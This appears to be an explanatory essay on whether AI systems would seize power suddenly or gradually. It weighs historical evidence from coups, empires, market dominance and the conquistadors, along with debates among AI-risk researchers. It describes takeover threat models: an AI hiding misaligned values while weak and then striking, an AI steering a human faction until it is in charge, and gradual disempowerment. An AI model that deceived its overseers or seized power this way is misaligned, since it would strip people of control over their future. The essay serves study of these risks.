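# Will AI systems gain power quickly or gradually, and does human history tell us?

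## What is the argument from human history?

Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence disagree about how AI systems might come to hold power over human affairs. Some expect a sudden break, in which one system, or a group of them, slips out of human control and takes over within days or months. Others expect AI systems to pick up wealth and responsibility piece by piece, much as people, companies and governments have done, and they cite that history as evidence. Written out as premises, their argument goes roughly like this:

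1. People, firms and states usually gain power gradually.
2. AI systems will resemble people in the ways that matter here, or will at least act in the same world and meet the same obstacles.
3. So AI systems will gain power gradually too, and a sudden takeover is unlikely.

Critics reply that people gained power slowly because they had to, so human history is poor evidence about an AI system that could gain power faster.

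That reply depends on the constraint explanation, which is that people gained power slowly because they lacked the ability or opportunity to go faster. The rival preference explanation is that they gained it slowly, or stopped, because they did not want more, given what it would take to get it. Neither explanation alone settles whether history is a good guide to AI. AI systems might run into the same constraints that held people back, in which case history is a decent guide. If people mostly held back by choice, that is reassuring only about AI systems that want roughly what people want.

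### The terms

Money, force, authority, allies and computing capacity are all forms of power, because each is a means to a wide range of ends. Seeking power in this sense is not necessarily wrong. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who co-founded the company Mechanize, has complained that talk of "power-seeking AI" obscures this, since a person who works an honest job to buy food is seeking power too. His complaint bears on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. Barnett accepts something like this for control over resources in general, but he does not think it extends to theft and violence as ways of getting them.

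A takeover happens when one or more AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, by force or otherwise. Under this definition, a takeover could last an afternoon or forty years, so someone can accept the whole argument from history and still expect a slow takeover.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. The most often proposed mechanism for a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better still. "Foom" is the informal name for recursive self-improvement so rapid that a system goes from modest to vastly superhuman ability in days, weeks or months.

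People use "foom" loosely, which causes confusion. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier described foom as a loop that ends in a single agent with more mental ability than all humans together. The book, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation behind the book's worldview, replied in a 2025 essay, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, that he saw no reason why several systems could not take off side by side. Collier later granted that she had picked the most extreme formulation available, but she still held the narrower view that the book's scenario needs a radical break between the first dangerous system and everything before it.

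A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world if it tries, though it may never try.

"Gradually" can mean in small steps or over a long time, and Harms accused Collier of conflating the two. He pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario whose forecasters extended existing trends and still ended up with an intelligence explosion. The arithmetic supports him, since a quantity that doubles every month never jumps but is 4,096 times larger after a year. Most of the human cases that people cite in this debate involved both small steps and long durations. The argument is reassuring mainly because of the long durations. Small steps in quick succession would leave human institutions very little time to respond.

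### Three speeds

The question "how fast will AI systems gain power?" mixes up three rates, which can differ from one another. The first is how quickly the systems get better at things. The second is how quickly they turn that ability into power, in the form of money, authority or allies. The third is how quickly decisions about humanity's future pass from people to AI systems.

An AI system's abilities can grow faster than its power. If a system overtook every human biologist within a month but had to engineer new organisms to gain power, it would still have to wait for laboratory experiments. In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier reported that the biologists she had asked were extremely sceptical that anyone could do such engineering without many rounds of real experiments, which take a long time to set up. She allowed that they might be wrong. She concluded more broadly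 that there is a wide range of ability in which AI systems outperform human experts but still cannot take over on their own, and that what happens in that range depends on how people respond.

Power can also grow without any increase in ability. For example, a company might use an AI model to draft purchase orders for a year, then one day let the same model approve them, which would immediately give it control of a budget.

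Control can change hands suddenly after a slow buildup, as when a political party spends thirty years gathering members and money and then takes office in a day. It can also move while the formal offices stay the same, with officials keeping their titles and signing documents long after the real decisions have started being made elsewhere. This makes the transfer hard to date. Another participant in the same discussion objected to treating the day of an open takeover as the important one, arguing that people might lose the ability to reverse course much earlier, without anybody noticing.

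Human history provides much more evidence about some of these three rates than others. A founder who turns a workshop into an industrial empire over forty years gains power while her ability stays roughly fixed. Careers like hers are evidence about how quickly ability converts into power, and the histories of parties and states are evidence about the transfer of control. Neither provides much evidence about what happens when the agent's own ability is also rising steeply, which is what people who worry about foom have in mind.

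### Who makes the argument, and in what form

The numbered premises are a reconstruction, because the argument from history is scattered across outlines and comment threads, usually mixed with other considerations. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) describe much the same problem in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, where they complain that their critics in AI safety offer no standard argument to rebut and share no single unifying text.

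Barnett comes closest to it. In an outline for an essay against the sudden-takeover picture, he broke that picture into four steps:

- Someone develops an AI agent, or a collective of agents, whose values differ badly from ours.
- While the agent is weak, it has reason to lie about its values, because people might otherwise shut it down.
- Once it is powerful enough, it suddenly strikes and takes over the world.
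- With nothing left to restrain it, it remakes everything to suit its own goals, which is very bad for us.

In Barnett's alternative, the AI agents still have different values and a motive to hide them, but they never carry out the strike. They compromise, trade and work within a system of laws indefinitely, as people with conflicting aims do now. Because those laws would develop out of existing institutions, Barnett expects humans to keep substantial legal rights and perhaps a good deal of wealth from their investments, even if they become "relatively powerless" next to the AI systems.

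Barnett's version of the argument relies mostly on AI systems facing the same world as people, and less on their resembling people inside. That world includes rivals of comparable strength, laws with some force behind them, and losses from fighting. The argument doesn't assume that AI systems will have good character, and Barnett notes elsewhere that one might follow moral norms simply because laws and incentives punish those who break them. He supports his view partly by pointing to how widely, though unevenly, wealth and power are spread among people, firms and nations today, and partly by claiming that trade is usually more beneficial than war. His argument could still hold if AI motives turned out to be strange. But it is more exposed to the constraint explanation, because if rivals and laws are what slowed people down, the argument depends on whether they would slow an AI system too.

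A reference class is a set of past cases that forecasters consider similar enough to a new case to predict it, and the choice of class can decide the forecast. One reader of Barnett's outline asked why the relative power of different biological species should not count. Humans hold nearly all the power in that comparison, and that imbalance did not come about through trade. Barnett himself allowed that revolutions are a reasonable reference class, so he called a decisive strike by AI "still somewhat plausible". He put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next fifty years at perhaps 10%, with a higher chance in the very long run. Another reader asked whether he meant fifty calendar years or fifty years as fast-thinking AI systems would experience them. The distinction matters because a great deal of politics could fit into a short calendar time if most of the participants think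 far faster than we do.

A slow transfer of power may also be dangerous. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022), of the research group AI Impacts, outlines the standard case for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI before listing the gaps she sees in it. In her outline, superhuman AI could destroy humanity rapidly, through powerful technology or an intelligence explosion, or it could gradually gain control of the future, because greater intelligence makes power and resources easier to get. Either route would be enough to make AI an existential risk, and someone persuaded by the argument from human history has ruled out only the rapid one.

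*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the slow route at length. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many small handovers of work and decisions to AI, without any seizure of control. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states respond to people partly because they depend on human labour and thought, so voting and consumer choice lose some of their influence as AI replaces both. In both this future and Barnett's peaceful one, AI systems work inside existing institutions and humans end up with little power. Barnett and Kulveit et al. disagree largely about whether humans would still be safe and whether they would have agreed to this outcome.

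### The comparison with enhanced humans

The most vivid version of the argument replaces the AI systems with people. Barnett has used it to separate the claim that AIs will become smarter than humans, which he accepts, from the claim that they will overthrow governments. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* stated it more fully while disputing the book's premise that humanity gets only one chance to learn how to build a safe superintelligence.

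Suppose that genetic engineering keeps improving until some people are smarter, stronger and healthier than any ordinary human. Each cohort is somewhat more capable than the one before. Its members take on more responsibility, rise in companies and governments, and come to own a larger share of the world's wealth. Control passes to them gradually, by ordinary economic and political means, and nobody ever builds a single "superhuman" who conquers the world. The commenter expects AI to gain power the same way, through successive waves of deployment.

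The commenter grants that the enhanced people could at some point seize power by force if they coordinated. This is a large concession, because the constraint on them would then be gone and they would together hold a decisive strategic advantage. In the story they carry on with their careers anyway, so peace at that stage depends on what they want and how bad they think a coup would be.

So the comparison assumes human-like motives. Enhanced people would have ordinary parents and probably ordinary friends, and would care about their reputation and the law for the usual human reasons. An AI system might have none of these ties. But human motives may not be safe either. In the comments on *How to make superbabies*, an essay on genetic enhancement, one reader discussed the "second species" worry, that people who create a more intelligent kind of being may end up at its mercy. The reader argued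 that this worry applies much more to enhanced humans than to AI, because we already know how badly humans can behave and how little regard many of them have for animals they consider less intelligent. This argument makes the comparison somewhat less reassuring, although it is also an analogy and concerns how enhanced people would treat everyone else, not how quickly they would gain power.

The other assumption is about pace. A child with engineered genes needs about twenty years to grow up and start a career, and an improved technique helps only the children who come after it. Voters, courts and employers would have decades to get used to the first cohort before the second had any influence. AI developers do not face this delay. In an earlier sketch of how AI might go badly, Barnett himself described robots and AI going from producing 10% of economic output to nearly all of it in one to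 ten years, much less than a human generation.

A reader pressed Barnett on what a peaceful change would look like at that speed. In the reader's scenario, AI systems win the right to own property but get no say in politics, and within a few years they hold more than 95% of all capital. Human governments might well tax or confiscate it. Bringing the AI systems into politics would mean giving up something as basic as one person, one vote, and the result would look more like an abrupt negotiated deal than a gradual rise. Barnett agreed that this was a real problem and thought it much stronger than the other arguments he had heard for expecting a violent and sudden takeover.

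## How quickly have people and states gained power?

The argument from history rests on the premise that people, firms and states usually gain power gradually. Researchers have collected decent data on some kinds of power, but nobody has put them on one scale. Political scientists date coups to the day, historians of empire measure land, and economists track shares of wealth or sales over decades. Some of these data fit the premise well and others fit it poorly.

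### Coups

Coups are the obvious place to look for exceptions. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists into 1,259 alleged coups, confirmed 450 under their definition, and added seven from their own search of the news. Of these 457 attempts, in 94 countries, 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

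The total has since grown to 491 coups since 1950 in *coups and regimes*, which uses a later version of the data. That is roughly one for every 25 country-years, and about half succeeded. Noon Post counts 492 worldwide and 220 in Africa, of which 109 succeeded. Powell and Thyne have tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and have announced substantial revisions, so these totals may soon change. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a rival dataset covering 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies.

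None of these counts measures how long a coup takes; the seven-day rule concerns how long the plotters keep power. The evidence on speed comes from individual cases, which usually last hours or days. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) reports that soldiers in the Niger attempt fought forces loyal to the junta across the capital for several hours before the government regained control. In Benin in December 2025, about a dozen plotters captured the national television station, occupied a military camp and took the two most senior army officers hostage. Modern Ghana's *Benin’s failed coup*, by the scholar who maintains a third coup dataset, suggests that the plot lost momentum largely because neighbouring countries intervened militarily.

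*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973 as a precedent for suddenly losing control to AI. President Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the congressional vote from 36% to 44% six months earlier, but the armed forces still defected, and Chile spent the next 17 years under military dictatorship.

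People have quickly seized the top office of a state hundreds of times. Coup datasets don't show what fraction of political power people gain this way, because their definition of a coup excludes the slower routes. Powell and Thyne left out rebellions, mass protests, legal removals and 52 cases in which a sitting leader grabbed extra powers. Election winners also usually acquire all the powers of the office on a single day.

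### Elected leaders who dismantle checks

Political scientists have also studied leaders who already hold office and want more power than it gives them. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), Nancy Bermeo argued that classic coups had become rarer since the Cold War, as had self-coups, in which a leader suspends the constitution at one stroke. What she called executive aggrandisement had become more common. Elected leaders weaken the courts, the press and other checks one at a time, mostly by legal means and often with a parliamentary majority behind them. (Why they choose small steps is a question for a later section.)

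The usual data on this come from V-Dem, a project that surveys experts on the state of democracy in each country. Its 2025 report listed 45 countries as moving towards autocracy at the end of 2024. That count is little help in measuring speed, but one can estimate speed by counting the years between when a leader takes power and when the country stops qualifying as a democracy.

Patrice Talon won Benin's presidency in 2016, and Modern Ghana reports that the country had slipped into electoral autocracy by 2019, when opposition candidates could not compete in parliamentary elections. The same shift took most of a decade in Hungary. Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and had a new constitution in force by January 2012, but V-Dem continued to class Hungary as a democracy until its 2020 report.

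Estimates like these are rough. Yearly scores can't show changes that happen within a few months, and a country that slides steadily will appear to jump when it crosses the line between two categories. Some cases are also much faster. Adolf Hitler became German chancellor on 30 January 1933, and 52 days later parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let his government make laws without it.

Slow gains can also reverse. V-Dem's scores for Benin have recovered slightly since 2022. The opposition was able to compete in the elections of January 2023, and Talon confirmed in 2025 that he would not seek a third term.

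Coup leaders often need years for this stage too. Ibrahim Traoré took control of Burkina Faso in September 2022, but his regime dissolved the political parties only in January 2026, according to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches*. Mali's rulers banned parties in 2025, four years after the second of two coups. In both countries soldiers took the presidency quickly and then spent years closing off the legal ways of removing them. These gains could be called either "sudden" or "gradual", depending on whether the word refers to taking office or gaining secure control of the country.

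### Empires

The standard data on empires come from Rein Taagepera, a political scientist who published a series of papers between 1978 and 1997 on the size of large states. He estimated how much land each state controlled at successive dates and plotted area against time. Many of the curves are roughly S-shaped, with a slow start, a steep middle and a plateau.

Empires took very different lengths of time to reach their full size. By Taagepera's estimates, Rome peaked at about 5 million square kilometres in AD 117, nearly four centuries after it gained control of peninsular Italy. Alexander the Great controlled slightly more when he died in 323 BC, eleven years after he crossed into Asia. The Mongols reached about 24 million square kilometres within roughly a century of Genghis Khan uniting the steppe tribes in 1206. The British Empire peaked at about 35.5 million square kilometres in 1920,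 more than three hundred years after the first lasting English colony in America was founded.

Alexander's conquests are a somewhat misleading example of growth. Most of what he conquered was the Persian Empire, which earlier kings had assembled and which already had provinces, roads and tax collectors. He replaced the people at the top, and his generals broke up the empire within a generation of his death. Area is also a crude measure of power, because a ruler may control a large stretch of steppe or desert on the map but be able to get little out of it.

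With those caveats, it is fair to say that empires usually grew gradually, if gradual means over decades or longer. But the exceptions are very large, and a forecaster who had studied only the median empire would have been badly unprepared for Alexander's conquests.

### Wealth and market share

Wealth fits the premise better, at least in the aggregate. The *World Inequality Report 2026* estimates that the richest 0.001% of adults, fewer than 60,000 people, owned almost 4% of the world's wealth in 1995 and a little over 6% thirty years later. Single fortunes can grow much faster. Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook in February 2004 and was on the *Forbes* list of billionaires in 2008. But nobody has ever turned an ordinary fortune into a sizeable share of the world's wealth.

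Market share moves faster, partly because markets can be small and companies can buy their rivals. Standard Oil had a small share of American oil refining when John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded it in 1870, and about 90% a decade later. Much of that growth came suddenly. In a few months of 1872, the company absorbed 22 of its 26 competitors in Cleveland. Google's share grew more gradually. A federal judge found in 2024 that Google had handled about 80% of US search queries in 2009 and nearly 90% in 2020.

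### How often does one agent hold most of the power?

Barnett uses figures like these to study how much power any one agent ends up with, more than how quickly anyone rose. In the outline described in the previous section, he suggests forecasting the distribution of power among AI agents from three existing distributions: wealth among individuals, power among nations and revenue among businesses. He thinks most of these resemble a Pareto distribution and that a single agent rarely holds more than about 80% of the power. So before considering the details of the technology, he would assign a low probability to one unified agent being able to take over the world easily.

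In a Pareto distribution, the fraction of holders who own more than some amount *x* shrinks in proportion to *x*^(−α), where α is a constant. If a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the wealth, α is about 1.16, but that four-fifths belongs to a large group whose members may dislike one another. A lower α means more concentration at the very top. When α is below 1, the largest holder tends to keep a substantial share of the total no matter how many others there are. So a Pareto distribution doesn't rule out a dominant agent, and Barnett's argument depends mostly on the particular cases he picked.

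At the scale of the whole world, those cases support him. The British Empire, the largest in Taagepera's data, held about a quarter of the world's land. In smaller domains, a share above 80% is fairly common. Standard Oil and Google both passed it, and a working state controls nearly all the organised armed force on its territory. The United States owned every nuclear weapon from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Dominance therefore looks rarer the more broadly one defines the domain. This record is less reassuring about an AI system taking over one country or industry than about one taking over the entire world.

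The classes also compare people with people, or organisations with organisations, and the members of each class don't differ much in basic ability. That may not be true of AI systems and people. A reader had raised with Barnett the comparison between biological species, which differ more in ability. All humans together weigh several times as much as all wild mammals, and our livestock weigh considerably more than we do. If the differences between advanced AI systems and people are more like those between species than those between companies, we can learn very little about such systems from Barnett's 80% figure.

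The comparison with species is stronger evidence about how lopsided power can become than about how quickly that happens. Humans took many thousands of years to become dominant, although the pace rose steeply towards the end, which a later section covers. It is also a single case, whereas Barnett's comparison draws on thousands of companies and billions of people. Someone could reasonably give both comparisons some weight. Barnett expects many readers to find his reference classes weak and to want arguments specific to AI.

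### The conquistadors

An agent might also be able to take over the world without first holding most of the power in it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, argued this in a 2020 essay about three conquests of the early sixteenth century. He was replying to people who thought an entity would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, in June 1520, but he returned with a much larger army and took the city in August 1521. Francisco Pizarro marched into the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 men. He ambushed and captured the emperor, Atahualpa, that November, then executed him and occupied the capital, Cuzco, in 1533. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque took the ports of Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz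 in 1515, with forces of 1,000 to 3,000 men. These ports gave Portugal a hold on much of the trade of the Indian Ocean.

Kokotajlo infers that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it starts with a tiny fraction of the resources, knows little about the place and spends much of its time fighting itself. Cortés had to defeat an army that his own superiors had sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's side fell into civil war. Technology helped, but Kokotajlo doubts that it was enough. He thinks that if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they would not have conquered Mexico. He credits the difference to strategic and diplomatic skill, which the Spanish and Portuguese had built up in earlier conquests. By analogy, an AI system might take over in mildly favourable circumstances with abilities somewhat better than its opponents'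 and no miraculous weapons. It might even work through people, by advising one human faction that defeats the others and then finds that the AI system is in charge.

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) uses the same conquests as an analogy for a sudden takeover, though by a small group of people who control AI. Its analogy for a gradual takeover is the spread of Western values, such as individualism and trust in abstract rules, which came to dominate large parts of the world because the societies that held them did well economically and militarily. The two analogies overlap in time and partly in place, since European expansion involved both conquest and the spread of these values.

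Historians would accept most of Kokotajlo's dates and numbers but would put more weight on the conquerors' local allies. At the final siege of Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, by some estimates up to 200,000. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Aztecs for generations. Ross Hassig, an anthropologist who specialises in Aztec warfare, treats the conquest largely as a war among the peoples of Mexico in which the Spaniards tipped the balance. Pizarro also had help from peoples the Incas had conquered, and he arrived just as Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his brother. At Goa, Albuquerque worked with a local privateer named Timoji.

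A few hundred conquistadors joined a huge coalition and came out in charge of it, which is arguably a more worrying precedent than if they had overpowered an empire by themselves. Kokotajlo also stresses diplomacy, and asks why no ambitious local ruler managed to play the Europeans off against one another in the same way. He attributes this partly to the conquistadors' experience and partly to their being united in the ways that mattered, despite their feuds.

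Kokotajlo's critics focused on disease. One reader, citing Jared Diamond and other writers on the period, argued that smallpox and other Old World infections had wrecked American societies before the conquerors arrived, so technology and strategy mattered relatively little. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. In the Americas, he argued, it caused chaos and reduced the empires' strength by at most about 90%, which still left the conquistadors hugely outnumbered. Barnett disagreed. Another participant summarised his view as being that a society that loses 90% of its people has lost its chain of command and is hardly a civilisation, so its power falls by much more than 90%.

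Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had already entered Tenochtitlan, so it can't explain how he got that far. Mexico did lose something like 90% of its population, but over roughly a century of repeated epidemics. The share who died during the two years of the war was much smaller. Still, the first outbreak killed Cuitláhuac, who had become the Aztec ruler during the fighting. In Peru, an epidemic in the 1520s probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac, whose death set off the civil war Pizarro found when he arrived. Barnett's point about the chain of command therefore still holds.

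Kokotajlo first responded to the criticism by adding the caveat that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He had relied on Wikipedia for the essay. After reading three long history books, he withdrew the caveat and said his original claims had been correct. He may be right about Albuquerque, although one reader gave much of the credit to Portuguese sailing technology. The caveat still seems worth keeping for Pizarro, because it is hard to imagine 168 men conquering a united Inca Empire under a secure ruler, though there is no way to test this.

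The conquistadors failed more often than Kokotajlo allowed. He argued that he had not cherry-picked their few successes, because there were not many failures to set against them. But Albuquerque attacked Aden in 1513 and failed to take it. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four reached Mexico alive. Hernando de Soto spent three years marching through what is now the southern United States, died there in 1542 and made no lasting conquests. Neither Narváez nor de Soto found a large empire with a single capital and ruler to capture, which may be why they failed.

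### Where the clock starts

The speed of almost any of these cases depends on when one starts counting. General Abdourahamane Tiani overthrew Niger's president within days in July 2023, but he had commanded the presidential guard for twelve years, as allAfrica notes. Without those years he would have had no loyal troops in the palace, so his rise could be counted as taking either days or twelve years.

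Some of the conquests followed longer preparations. By the time Albuquerque reached India, the Portuguese had spent about a century sailing down the African coast, capturing ports and building forts. The British East India Company had traded in India for well over a century before 1757, when its commander, Robert Clive, won the Battle of Plassey in less than a day because much of the opposing army had agreed to change sides. When the conquests ended is just as uncertain. The company acquired the right to collect Bengal's taxes only in 1765, and an independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572, forty years after Pizarro captured Atahualpa.

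Chin's two historical precedents show how much an event's apparent speed depends on whether its build-up is counted. His example of a gradual loss of control is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion. Chin counts it as gradual because the shift to automated trading had taken years. But his other precedent, the 1973 coup in Chile, also had a build-up, since the army had long existed and its officers had to conspire before they could strike. Timing the crash by its build-up and the coup by its final day makes the two look more different than they were.

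If all preparation counts, every gain in power is gradual, and the premise is true but useless. Most commanders of presidential guards never attempt a coup, so an observer in 2015 would have had little reason to think Tiani had begun a takeover. For anyone who hopes to prevent a seizure of power, it is more useful to measure from the point when others could have recognised the threat and still acted. By that measure, many coups are very fast, even when the plotters have spent years getting into position. But no dataset records when a threat became recognisable, and historians who know the outcome tend to find warning signs everywhere.

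### Attempts that left no record

Failed coups are harder to count than successful ones because they may never be reported in the news. Powell and Thyne found no evidence for 171 of the alleged coups in earlier lists. Some of these were probably data-entry errors, and others may have been real attempts known only to specialists with local sources. Powell and Thyne also excluded all plots and rumours, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression.

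In the Cline Center data, 54% of realised and attempted coups succeeded. Including the 281 conspiracies lowers the success rate to 41%, and nobody knows how many more conspiracies went unnoticed. *Coups and regimes* also points out that a failed coup can mean prison, exile or death, so nobody attempts one without some assurance of success. These rates therefore describe people who thought they had a good chance, and a randomly chosen officer would be far less likely to succeed.

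Failures are even more likely to go unrecorded when people seek power slowly. A failed coup usually leaves a record, such as a date and a list of arrests. A minister who spends ten years collecting allies and then stalls leaves nothing that a researcher could count, and most small companies that hoped to dominate a market closed before anyone outside had heard of them. So researchers can't tell from the data whether slow routes to power succeed more often than fast ones. If slow failures are as numerous as they seem, gradual gains look typical largely because far more people try to gain power slowly, and a few of them succeed.

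### Which kinds of power the premise fits

The premise that power is gained gradually holds best for wealth, where the largest shares have taken decades to build. It also holds for most empires and for most elected leaders who set out to escape constraints on their power, though Alexander and Hitler are important exceptions. It is mostly false for control of an existing government, because offices change hands within days, whether by election or coup, though the new ruler may then need years to become secure.

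In nearly all the fast cases, someone captured a structure that other people had already built. Coup leaders take over a working state, Alexander and Pizarro took over empires with their own officials and tax systems, and Standard Oil bought refineries that were already running. People who had to build their power from nothing almost always took much longer. If that pattern carries over to AI systems, history gives some reason to expect them to be slow at building new sources of power, but much less reason to expect them to be slow at taking control of existing armies, companies and governments.

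## Did people gain power slowly because they had to, or because they wanted no more?

Suppose a woman joins her town council at thirty, becomes mayor at forty-five and never runs for higher office. She may have wanted to be president all her life but lacked the money and the contacts. Or she may have had both and been content to stay mayor. Constraint explains the first case and preference the second, but someone who knew only her career couldn't tell which was true.

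People choose the option they value most among those open to them, so a modest choice alone doesn't show whether they strongly wanted power but had few options, or had many options but little desire for power. Nearly all the historical evidence on how fast people gain power has this problem. For example, coup datasets list the officers who attempted coups but omit those who could have tried and chose not to.

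The two explanations overlap because gaining power can be difficult or dangerous. A colonel with a loyal battalion could attempt a coup tomorrow, but he would probably die. He lacks a good opportunity, which fits the constraint explanation, and he doesn't want the presidency enough to risk his life for it, which fits the preference explanation. For anyone using history to forecast AI, it matters what deters him. If he fears only execution, he may move as soon as the government grows too weak to execute him. If he thinks coups are wrong, or would hate being president, he will stay in his barracks anyway. The most informative cases are therefore those in which gaining power suddenly became much easier and safer.

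### Inferring goals from behaviour

Even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour would leave part of this problem unsolved. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied computer programs that try to learn what people want by watching what they do. They describe a person using three mathematical objects:

- The policy, π, is what the person does in every possible situation.
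- The reward function, *R*, is how much the person values each action in each situation.
- The planner, *p*, turns those values into behaviour, and includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes.

The person's behaviour is then π = *p*(*R*). The observer knows π and wants to work out *R*.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is consistent with any goals if the observer may assume the right kind of incompetence. Their one-line proof is that some planner, meaning a rule for turning goals into actions, produces the observed behaviour whatever the person values. If a man loses at chess every night, his losses alone don't show whether he is trying to win and playing badly or losing on purpose.

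Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation, and some of the simplest explanations of a person's behavior are absurd. One is that the person values nothing and acts by reflex. Another is that he values exactly what he happens to do at each moment. A third is that he hates everything he does and reliably picks the worst option.

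Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image that is about equally simple. Reverse all the person's goals, then reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever goals it receives, and the two reversals cancel out. The behaviour is the same, but the person now wants the opposite of what we thought. (The argument assumes a "reasonable" computer language for measuring program length, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.)

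They conclude that an observer needs some assumptions about people that don't come from watching them. Humans seem to share such assumptions already, since we often agree about when somebody is being irrational. For example, we assume that Napoleon lost his army in Russia by mistake, not because he wanted to.

Historians know less than the observer in this proof, because they don't know what most people would have done with better options. They can learn some of this from cases in which people's options changed. It is harder to separate skill from desire. A failed conqueror may have been a poor general who wanted an empire very much, or a good one who didn't want it enough. We can usually guess which, because we know roughly what people are like, but we have much less basis for guessing about an AI system with unfamiliar motives.

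### The argument about takeover attempts

Barnett treats the historical record as evidence against a claim he often meets in discussions of AI risk, that powerful agents that don't fully share your values will have an incentive to take over the world from you by force. He says almost no one else fully shares his values, partly because he has unusual moral views and partly because everyone cares about themselves in particular, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him. He argues that if differing values were enough to produce takeover attempts, history would contain far more of them.

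This does show that differing values alone aren't enough to predict a takeover. The prediction also depends on what the agents could do and what they would have to risk or give up to try. But how rare attempts have been depends on whom one counts. Among people who command troops, attempts to seize a government aren't especially rare, as the hundreds of coups since 1950 show. Almost everyone else has no army, so their restraint is weak evidence about what they would do with one.

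The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote an influential report in 2021 on the risk from power-seeking AI. Critics objected that people seldom behave as the report's reasoning suggested. He replied that few people devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, because for most of them the effort would have a poor return, but most would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He thinks people ordinarily hold back because their abilities are close to those of their peers, laws and social pressure restrain them, and they have ethical objections to many ways of getting power. He expects almost everyone to seek some kinds of power when it is easy to get.

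The cheque example shows that people may want something very much even if they never do what it usually takes to get it. It is weaker evidence that they want to rule, because cashing a cheque is legal and harms nobody, and the money buys things without giving its owner authority over anyone else's life. If the paper across the street instead made whoever signed it ruler of the world until death, many people would presumably leave it there. Some would sign, but nobody has good data on how many.

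### Is useful power always worth pursuing?

Behind this disagreement is the idea of instrumental convergence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put into its standard form in 2012. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that writers often run together three claims of increasing strength:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
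- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The argument that power-seeking AI could end human control depends on the last of these, and Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly argued for the first. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Even fewer people pursue power over the whole world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because they would be unlikely to succeed, but he adds that most normal people find world domination "rather unappealing".

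The bank example is quite a good reply to the cheque example. Both men make power easy to get, but robbing a bank hurts people. If Thorstad is right about himself, his values would hold him back even if no outside obstacles remained. So showing that power is useful to an agent doesn't show that the agent will pursue it, let alone pursue all the power there is.

But Thorstad's restraint depends on those values. Someone who cares about fairness may pass up power, but we can't tell from his example whether an AI system would care about fairness. Thorstad says the burden of proof is on those who predict disaster to show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they'd accept the catastrophic disempowerment of humanity to gain power.

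Carlsmith has conceded part of this. He has called the discussion of instrumental convergence one of the weakest parts of his 2021 report, and he now sees no clean argument that AI systems would seek power in dangerous ways if they couldn't take over very easily and by many routes. Instead, he has a list of worries about such systems, which become more serious as takeover gets easier. (A later section covers his more detailed work since then on the incentives.) He and Thorstad agree that an agent won't necessarily seek power just because power would be useful to it, and they disagree mainly about what happens when power is very easy to get.

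Some researchers have tried to settle the matter with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known attempt in 2021. In their model an agent moves between states of the world and collects a reward in each. Thorstad presents their definition of the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent would collect from *s* onwards under its best plan. Subtracting *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s* now, leaves only future rewards. γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards, and E is an average over the goals the agent might have. A state therefore has a lot of power if an agent could do well from there whatever it wanted.

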